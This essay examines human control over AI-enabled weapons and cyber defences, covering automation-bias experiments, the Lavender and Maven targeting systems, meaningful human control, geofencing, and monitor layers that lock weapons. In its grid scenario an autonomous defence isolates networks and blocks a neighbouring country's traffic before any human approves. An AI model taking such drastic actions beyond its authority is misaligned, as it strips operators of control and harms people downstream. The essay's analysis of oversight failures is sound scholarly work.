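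They illustrate the gap with what they call a stylised scenario. A defence system monitors the computer network that links a grid's substations. It finds what look like malicious commands aimed at the protection relays and classifies them as a high-confidence threat. Within milliseconds it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys to mislead the intruder. These actions may well save the grid, but suppose they also contribute to a disruption elsewhere.

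Accountability fails because no operator approved isolating the network, and responsibility is spread among the people who designed, sold, configured and owned the system. Control of escalation fails because operators would normally warn their neighbours before a drastic step, but the system blocked the neighbours' traffic before anyone could call them. Transparency also suffers, since nobody could follow the system's reasoning at the time and investigators have to reconstruct it from logs. Grids also cross borders, so the defence may disrupt a neighbouring country's grid. It is unclear under existing law whether the state or the private operator would then be responsible, and the neighbour may mistake the disruption for an attack.

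Speed contributes more to some of these problems than to others. Escalation to a human clearly fails because there is no time to call anyone. The cross-border disruption, however, would be just as bad if a human operator had blocked the same traffic. Accountability does not have to be fast either, since courts and parliaments normally examine decisions long after they are made.

A British blackout shows that people can be held accountable for a disconnection that nobody approved at the time. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm lost output at almost the same time. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to stop the whole grid from collapsing. The energy regulator investigated, and three companies paid a total of £10.5 million. But the equipment followed fixed rules, so investigators could compare what it did with what engineers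 had programmed it to do. That comparison would be harder with a system that had chosen its own response.

The scenario also gives the system more freedom than most real ones have. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that in current practice such a defence could typically act only on the computer network, and would need human authorisation to change the relays' settings or physically switch the power. Their example of isolating a substation is ambiguous, because it could mean disconnecting the substation from the computer network or from the grid. Disconnecting it from the network does not cut the power, although operators may lose their remote view of the substation. Grid disconnection can leave people without electricity, and current practice reserves it for humans, apart from relays following fixed rules.

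### Choosing whom to cut off

The defensive AI in Timmers's example would do the more drastic thing and shut down part of the electricity grid to stop a cyberattack.

Suppose that cutting power to either of two districts would stop the attack. One has a hospital with backup generators. The other has fewer people, but several hundred of them depend on electric medical equipment at home. An engineer can estimate how many people would lose power and for how long, but deciding whose safety should come first is a political choice, even if technicians are the only people involved.

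The British equipment also followed a choice about whom to disconnect, and Newcastle Airport was among the places that lost power. But people had set the order of disconnection beforehand, so others could object to it and have it changed. An AI that picked the district during an attack might do better, for instance by checking whether the hospital's generators were working. Citizens could then question the instructions it had been given, but no person would have chosen the district, so nobody could explain to its residents why they had made that choice.

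Yazdinejad and colleagues expect private infrastructure companies to run most of these systems, so ministers may also have little direct involvement in the decision. The armed forces have a clearer chain of command, but Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security*, still see a need for mechanisms that keep the strategic decisions of highly autonomous systems in line with national interests and the law.

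### When delay is worse than error

An immediate response is better than waiting for a person when

$$p \times H > (1 - p) \times C$$

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the extra harm that waiting would allow and *C* is the cost of responding to a false alarm. With the detector described above, *p* is about 1%, so *H* must be about 100 times *C*. Disconnecting a laptop for 15 minutes costs very little, while ransomware can paralyse a whole company, so the machine should probably go ahead. If the response is to cut off a district's electricity, *C* includes accidents, lost heating and perhaps deaths, and a 1% chance of being right is nowhere near enough.

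*H* is only the harm caused by waiting, so it can be small even when the attack is severe. If an intruder needs half an hour to spread and a specialist can respond in five minutes, waiting adds little harm. It can add much more when software spreads by itself. In 2017 the NotPetya malware reportedly brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, too fast for any analyst to intervene.

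The essay in The Cipher Brief argues that human review can make defenders lose, but it also calls for separating reversible from irreversible actions, and contained effects from uncontained ones. Blocking an internet address is usually reversible, because a person can unblock it a few minutes later with little to repair. Wiping a machine is irreversible unless there is a good backup. An operator who cuts off electricity can restore it by closing the breaker, but cannot undo any harm the outage caused a patient. A response should therefore count as reversible only if people can undo its consequences as well as the command.

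Even routine defensive measures can fail this test. In July 2024, CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Trying the update on a small group of computers first would have spared most of the others, and the delay of an hour or two is worth accepting unless an attack is already spreading.

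Engineers can make many responses easier to undo. For example, a block can expire after ten minutes unless a person renews it, so that an unnoticed mistake does not last all night.

They can also segment the network, dividing it into parts with few connections between them. An intruder then takes longer to move between parts, which gives people more time to decide. A false alarm also does less damage, because the defence can isolate one part and leave the rest running. Segmentation therefore reduces both *H* and *C* in the formula.

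People who can run a system by hand also lose less from an attack or a mistaken shutdown. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the companies' networks for months, so people would have had plenty of time to stop them if anyone had noticed. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A more automated grid, with fewer crews who knew how to switch it by hand, might have taken much longer to recover, and even six hours is too long for someone whose ventilator has a two-hour battery.

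## How much can a human supervisor control?

A human supervisor controls a system only to the extent that they can change what it does. To do this, they need enough time to decide, information that does not come from the machine, the competence to judge that information, the authority to refuse, and a working way to intervene.

A crew facing a very fast missile lacks time. The operators near Bakhmut had time, but could not call off their drones once the drones cut the link. A lack of authority can be harder to see. If an army makes analysts justify every refusal in writing but not every approval, some will approve targets they doubt. The Patriot's record in 2003 shows how the other requirements fail and how several can fail together.

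### What the Patriot inquiries found

The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq killed the two crew of the British Tornado and the pilot of the US Navy jet. The Royal Air Force investigated the Tornado's loss, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

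That crew had the authority and the means to hold fire, but they had almost no independent reason to doubt the classification and little training in how to question it.

In the Navy jet's case, the crew's means of intervening caused the problem. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in his book *Army of None* (2018) that crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, this was enough to fire them, even though nobody had given an order to fire.

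The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence favourably but criticised how crews used it. In its 2005 summary, the board described operators trained to trust the software. That trust might suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's main phase, and Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to produce an error eventually. Cyber defenders face the same base-rate problem.

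### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on both in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

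Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

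Participants with some AI background relied on AI more than those with the least or the most. After receiving AI advice, those with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust the technology but not enough to see its limits.

The study is weaker evidence of automation bias than its size suggests. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these percentages include cases where the advice was right. Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have averaged 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

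In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. This time they separated good advice from bad and looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

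Cadets did not make better use of good advice than the other group. In about 45% of all trials, participants in both groups kept their original answer even though the AI had given them the right one. The paper counts this as algorithm aversion but acknowledges that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

The result is encouraging for military training, with reservations. The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but cadets also differ from civilians in other ways that could explain it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The paper interprets this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right half the time either way, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. A real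 operator who relies on such assurances depends on the people who tested the system.

People do much worse when they cannot check the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants chose whether to fire a missile.

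The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The participants were civilians, and the task did not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. But they were uncertain and had only a fading memory to check the robot against, which put them in roughly the same position as the Patriot crew.

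Expertise and good information do not always keep people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestion. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI assistance. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists went from rating 80% of mammograms correctly to 20%. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%, even though they had the image in front of them and enough training to read it.

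Reliable machines may therefore be the hardest to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system identify 500 targets correctly has good reason to trust its next identification, which makes a rare mistake harder to catch.

### Attention and skill

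A supervisor may also fail to notice that anything needs a decision. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. A person supervising a mostly reliable weapon must likewise watch for rare errors.

Automation can help tired people, but it does not remove the risks of fatigue. In the 2025 study *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, participants searched for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert, but their performance with it did not decline as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so they were less likely to ask for a second opinion on these errors.

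A person supervising several machines in a fight also runs short of attention. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot whose accompanying drones send a list of targets to choose from. If the list mistakenly includes a civilian aircraft, the pilot may not notice the error in the rush.

Skill fades more slowly, and the best recent evidence again comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. But if the AI caused it, a few months are enough to weaken the skill a supervisor needs to disagree with the machine.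 An air defence crew that almost never classifies targets by hand could lose that skill too, and armies would have to pay for regular practice without the automation.

More human intervention can make a system less safe. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies the launch better and manual corrections cause crashes. She argues that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. But unlike deciding whether the people in a building are combatants, a catapult launch is the same physical problem every time, and everyone agrees what success looks like.

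### Brief checks in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the best-known allegation that human review had become a formality. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers often checked only that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

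The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds per target was probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and write that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an officer could spend 20 seconds on a final approval after analysts had spent much longer on the file. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happened without the military's records.

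If commanders did choose the level of confidence, they had a great deal of control, even if the officer who approved each target had very little. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. A reviewer who checked only that each target was a man would have left nearly all of those errors in place, because that check cannot show whether a man was wrongly marked.

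Speed was part of the attraction. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used its Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

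Maven shows data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer vision models find possible targets and put a yellow box around them, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven.

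A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That is the interval between targets, though, and not the time that anyone spends on each. If *k* teams work in parallel around the clock on *N* targets a day, each target can get

$$t = \frac{k \times 86{,}400}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

One team would have 86 seconds for each target, while each of 20 teams would have about 29 minutes. But if a single officer has to approve every strike, that officer still has only 86 seconds for each one, no matter how many teams prepare the files.

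The first day was also exceptional. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That averages about one target every four minutes, so if 20 teams shared the work, each would have about 84 minutes per target. Military staffs usually prepare many of the targets for an opening attack well in advance, so the rate of strikes may be a poor guide to how long anyone reviewed them. Information about a target prepared early can go out of date, which officials have given as one cause of the strike on a school in Minab. Targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher on a truck, leave much less time for review.

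Adding teams conflicts with one of Maven's main attractions, its small staff. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, 20 people working separately would each have 72 seconds per decision. Giving every decision half an hour would take 500 reviewers working at once.

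Maven's supporters can reply that the software leaves more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, an analyst who took 100 minutes over a target spent three of them on analysis. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could finish in ten minutes and spend all ten on analysis. Faster targeting therefore need not reduce scrutiny, as long as commanders do not use all the time saved to strike more targets.

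When analysts collected the data by hand, they had a chance to notice that two sources disagreed. If Maven assembles all the evidence for a target it proposed, the reviewer may have little independent information, even with plenty of time. Parallel teams do not help, because they all look at the same map.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that outside experts fear approval could become a formality. Cooper's assurance does not rule this out, since a person who accepts every recommendation is still making the final decision. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes the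 Maven software, declined to comment on how the software performed in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### How many errors survive review?

The number of mistakes that get past a reviewer depends on how many recommendations the machine makes, how often it is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches:

$$\text{surviving errors} = \text{recommendations} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

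Suppose two armies each use a system that recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers in the first army catch 20 of the errors and approve 80 wrong targets, while reviewers in the second catch 80 and approve 20. Both armies could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

Experiments give some idea of what share of a machine's errors people catch. The table counts an error as caught when the participant answered correctly despite wrong advice from a machine, or from what they believed was a machine. One row comes from *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic.

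| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Errors surviving out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 92% | 8 |
| Comparable civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | 82% | 18 |
| People judging faces (Pearson and colleagues) | 55% | 45 |
| Very experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 46% | 54 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% | 80 |

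The tasks differ too much to rank the groups using the table, and none of the groups was under fire. The cadets' figure is probably better than could be expected in real targeting, because they had a clear picture to check against a short guide and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. A Maven analyst may see the yellow box before forming a judgement. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's recommendation. This reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning, but in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiments people answered first and still deferred to the robot.

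The three numbers in the formula also affect one another. A faster system produces more recommendations and, unless the army adds reviewers, leaves less time to check each one. Suppose a slow process yields 100 recommendations, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Two errors get through. If a faster process with the same error rate yields 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 80 get through. That is forty times as many missed errors from ten times as many recommendations.

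Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting correct recommendations. The formula leaves this out, but an air defence crew that wrongly rejects a warning may lose its ship.

### Unaided humans also err

One reply is that people made terrible targeting mistakes long before AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a human to make the decision.

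People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

People also defer to other people. Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study agreed with wrong advice in 17.9 of 40 cases when it supposedly came from an AI and in 16.7 when it supposedly came from humans, a difference that could be due to chance. People working without advice had misjudged about a third of such faces, so some of the errors in the table would have happened without any machine.

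A fair comparison would test people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI on the same targets, with the same raw intelligence and the same amount of time. It would count legitimate targets missed as well as wrong ones approved. The people should be trained operators, some of them tired, and the AI's mistakes should be as rare as they are in service, because frequent mistakes keep reviewers alert. The comparison would be unfair if it set the AI's score on clear images against human decisions made in a firefight, or if it measured the AI against an ideal officer with plenty of time.

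US military tests found that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly as of 2024, while human analysts identified 84%, according to Tech Brew. Maven has improved since then, but even a more accurate machine might not improve the combined accuracy of analysts and machine if analysts deferred to it when it was wrong and they would have been right.

The comparison has to cover the total number of errors as well as the rate. Suppose unaided officers strike 100 targets and get five wrong, while officers with AI strike 1,000 and get 20 wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but four times as many strikes hit the wrong people. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the other 900 strikes were necessary. If the army would have carried them out anyway, more slowly, the AI has prevented 30 mistakes. If the army carried them out only because the software produced the targets, the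 AI has led to 15 more mistakes.

Armed forces can learn their real error rates only by investigating what they hit. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features to prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

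## Can limits set in advance replace a decision in the moment?

A person who cannot control a weapon while it operates may still be able to control it beforehand. Engineers decide what it can do when they design and test it, and a commander decides where, when and against what to activate it. A captain who sets limits on a defensive gun and then goes to bed relies on this kind of control. The result is bounded autonomy, in which the system can act only within the limits of place, time, target and action that people have set.

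Suppose a navy wants to protect a port from uncrewed boats packed with explosives. Each night from 11 pm to 1 am, an armed drone patrols a strip of sea 10 km long and 4 km wide. It may attack explosive boats without asking anyone, but it must not attack the fishing boats that use the same water.

### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The phrase means that human involvement in the use of force must be real and not only formal, but people dispute what that requires. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

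Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply both tests to the people and the weapon together.

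The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The navy has a reason to spare boats with people aboard, so the drone's behaviour must depend on whether people are aboard. It must also rely on the right feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that identified explosive boats by their lack of lights would similarly mistake a fishing boat with a failed lamp for an explosive boat.

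The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With the patrol drone, tracing could fail even if everyone meant well. The programmers might know that it confuses boats in heavy rain but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander might accept that responsibility but believe the drone works in the rain.

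Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to approve each attack. Even so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that a weapon that starts attacks by itself in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. They also doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. They left open the possibility that better technology, training and limits on use could change this.

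According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system may also follow immediate reasons perfectly and still fail more distant ones. The drone might sink every boat that matches its target profile, as instructed, and so kill some of the people the patrol was supposed to protect.

### Wood's defence of systems out of the loop

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. He thinks the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons, is too strict. An owner controls a thermostat even though it does not respond to the fact that a sick visitor needs a warmer room. International law does not require weapons to respond to reasons either, and some weapons, such as grenades, do not.

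Wood places control in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when the farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still deployed.

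He also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload their will to. A drone that carries out a carefully planned attack extends the commander's will. An analyst who accepts whatever targets the software recommends has offloaded a decision, even though a human formally made it. The experiments on automation bias show how easily this can happen.

He argues that requiring direct control over every attack would effectively ban autonomous weapons, and would also rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the Phalanx gun but insists on human approval for each shot.

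Wood attaches the conditions that the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith and know its limitations, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. He adds that there may be other ethical or legal reasons not to use a weapon, even if it is under control.

### Objections to control in advance

Wood's idea of control may be too weak to protect anyone. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it negligently. By the same reasoning, a commander who launched the patrol drone without checking for fishing boats would have meaningful control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could deny this, because the drone would not respond to the commander's reasons for sparing the crews. Both sides would condemn the launch, so the dispute is partly about the word "control". But a government's promise of "meaningful human control"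 means very little to its citizens if reckless launches count.

The delay between decision and attack is a more serious difficulty. A grenade explodes within seconds, while the thrower's view of the scene is still roughly right. The patrol drone may attack almost two hours after anyone last considered what was in the water. Wood replies that precautions must increase with distance in time and space, and he compares autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. But anti-personnel mines kept killing civilians for decades after the decision to lay them, which is why most states have banned them.

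The patrol drone is still a favourable case for Wood because an uncrewed boat, unlike a soldier, cannot surrender after the launch.

Commanders cannot set good limits for a system they do not understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, how it would behave in the place where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well trained its operators are. A commander responsible for a dozen such systems would probably rely on summaries written by other people.

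It is also hard to tell whether a given system meets the standard. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contrasts Heather Roff and Moyes, who look for human judgement over each engagement, with Merel Ekelhof, who finds control spread across the process of choosing and attacking targets. It adds that the literature has no scored test for comparing systems. However, *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, from the research organisation TNO, reports a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control.

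Some military researchers object that such limits are too restrictive. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a demand for control. The objection matters less for a drone defending a port, which can be confined to the area because attackers have to come there anyway.

### Area and duration

Engineers can enforce a map boundary exactly, as long as the drone's calculated position is right. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe Safeguard, a NASA prototype that keeps civilian drones inside a permitted area. Before the flight, an operator loads the area as a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude. Safeguard then draws two lines inside the boundary. When the drone reaches the innermost line, the pilot or autopilot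 receives a warning and can turn back. At the next line, Safeguard can cut the power to the motors.

The distance between that second line and the boundary is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. If the patrol drone flies at 30 metres a second and a height of 100 metres, and wind and air resistance are ignored, this distance is

$$\varepsilon = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = 30\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{9.8}} \approx 136 \text{ metres}$$

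Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the algorithm in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2021) predicts when one is about to cross a boundary and selects a manoeuvre that keeps it inside. Doubling the distance between the warning line and the boundary gives the autopilot about four and a half seconds to turn.

Hayhurst's NASA slides on Safeguard list formally verified algorithms for detecting the boundary, meaning that the algorithms have been mathematically proved correct. The proof covers every position the drone could report, which no number of test flights could do, but it does not show that the reported position is true. Dill and colleagues warn that many commercial drones run the boundary check on the autopilot's own processor and sensors, so one fault can disable both the autopilot and the check. Safeguard has separate hardware and does not depend on satellite positioning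 alone.

An enemy can broadcast false satellite signals, a technique called spoofing. In May 2026 a Ukrainian official said that Russia was diverting Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states this way (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). The fuel depot strike led to the resignation in Latvia, which had neither launched the drone nor chosen its target. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* reports that Latvia also blamed Russian electronic warfare for a later incursion. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

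Defences against spoofing remain incomplete. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that a false signal can shift a drone's position slowly enough to resemble normal GPS drift, so some detectors miss it. Delay is also a problem. The prototype in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) located drones to within two metres but took about a second to react, mainly because its receiver updated once a second. The patrol drone would travel 30 metres in that time.

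The boundary limits where the drone can fly, but not where its weapons can hit. If the drone carries a missile with a range of 3 km, it can stay inside the strip and still hit a boat far outside it. The software therefore has to check the target's position as well.

Limits on duration are simpler. A clock can lock the weapon at 1 am, and a battery that runs out soon afterwards is a backup that does not depend on software. These limits cannot prevent mistakes while the weapon is still active.

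### Permitted targets and confidence thresholds

A list of permitted targets guarantees that the drone attacks only what its software classifies as an explosive boat, but not that the classification is right. A rule against attacking civilians is even harder to guarantee, because no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. The software has to infer it from things like a boat's shape, speed and heat, and two identical boats may have crews with different legal status.

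Image classifiers can also fail in ways a person would not expect. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) notes that small changes to an image can easily fool them. Wood suggests requiring several kinds of sensor to agree before an attack, but a small fishing boat with a powerful engine might look and sound like an explosive boat and give a similar radar echo.

The navy can also set a confidence threshold, so that the drone attacks only if the classifier's score is high enough. But a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance of being right unless engineers have checked the scores against real results, and scores that proved accurate in clear weather may not be accurate in fog.

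Raising the threshold also lets more explosive boats through. Suppose that at one setting the drone would attack 95 of every 100 explosive boats and one in 1,000 fishing boats. A stricter setting might reduce these figures to 80 in 100 and one in 10,000. Fewer fishermen would die, but 15 more explosive boats in every 100 would get past the drone. Choosing between these settings is a political decision, like choosing which district to cut off in a cyberattack.

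### Lost links and handover to a human

Engineers can program the drone to lock its weapon and fly home if it loses contact with its operator. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, recommends fallback behaviour that is cautious by default and returns control to the operator as soon as the connection or the system's confidence recovers.

Locking the weapon guarantees that the drone will not attack while nobody can call it off, but it also lets the enemy disarm the drone by jamming the link. If the navy wanted autonomy because it expected jamming, this fallback removes the benefit just when the navy needs it. Letting the drone continue under stricter limits, perhaps in a smaller area and against fewer kinds of target, would keep some of the benefit but also some of the risk. Flying home may not be safe either if the enemy is spoofing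 the drone's position.

Handover to a human works best for doubtful cases. If a boat's score falls just below the threshold, the drone can send video to an operator and will not attack unless the operator approves. But the operator needs time to understand the situation. An explosive boat 3 km from the port and travelling at 20 metres a second arrives in two and a half minutes, and the operator may be dealing with another drone.

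Another gap is that the drone hands over to the operator only the cases its software scores as doubtful. If the classifier mistakes a fishing boat for a target with a score of 99.9%, the operator never sees it.

### Software that blocks forbidden actions

All these limits are more reliable if separate software enforces them. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simpler controller that is safe, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them.

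On the patrol drone, a complex AI would find and select targets, but its requests to fire would go to a small, separate program. This program would check the drone's position, the target's position, the time, the link and the classifier's score, and would keep the weapon locked if any check failed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a layer restricts what the AI has the authority to do without verifying the AI itself. Engineers therefore have to prove the correctness of a few hundred lines of code rather than millions of learned parameters.

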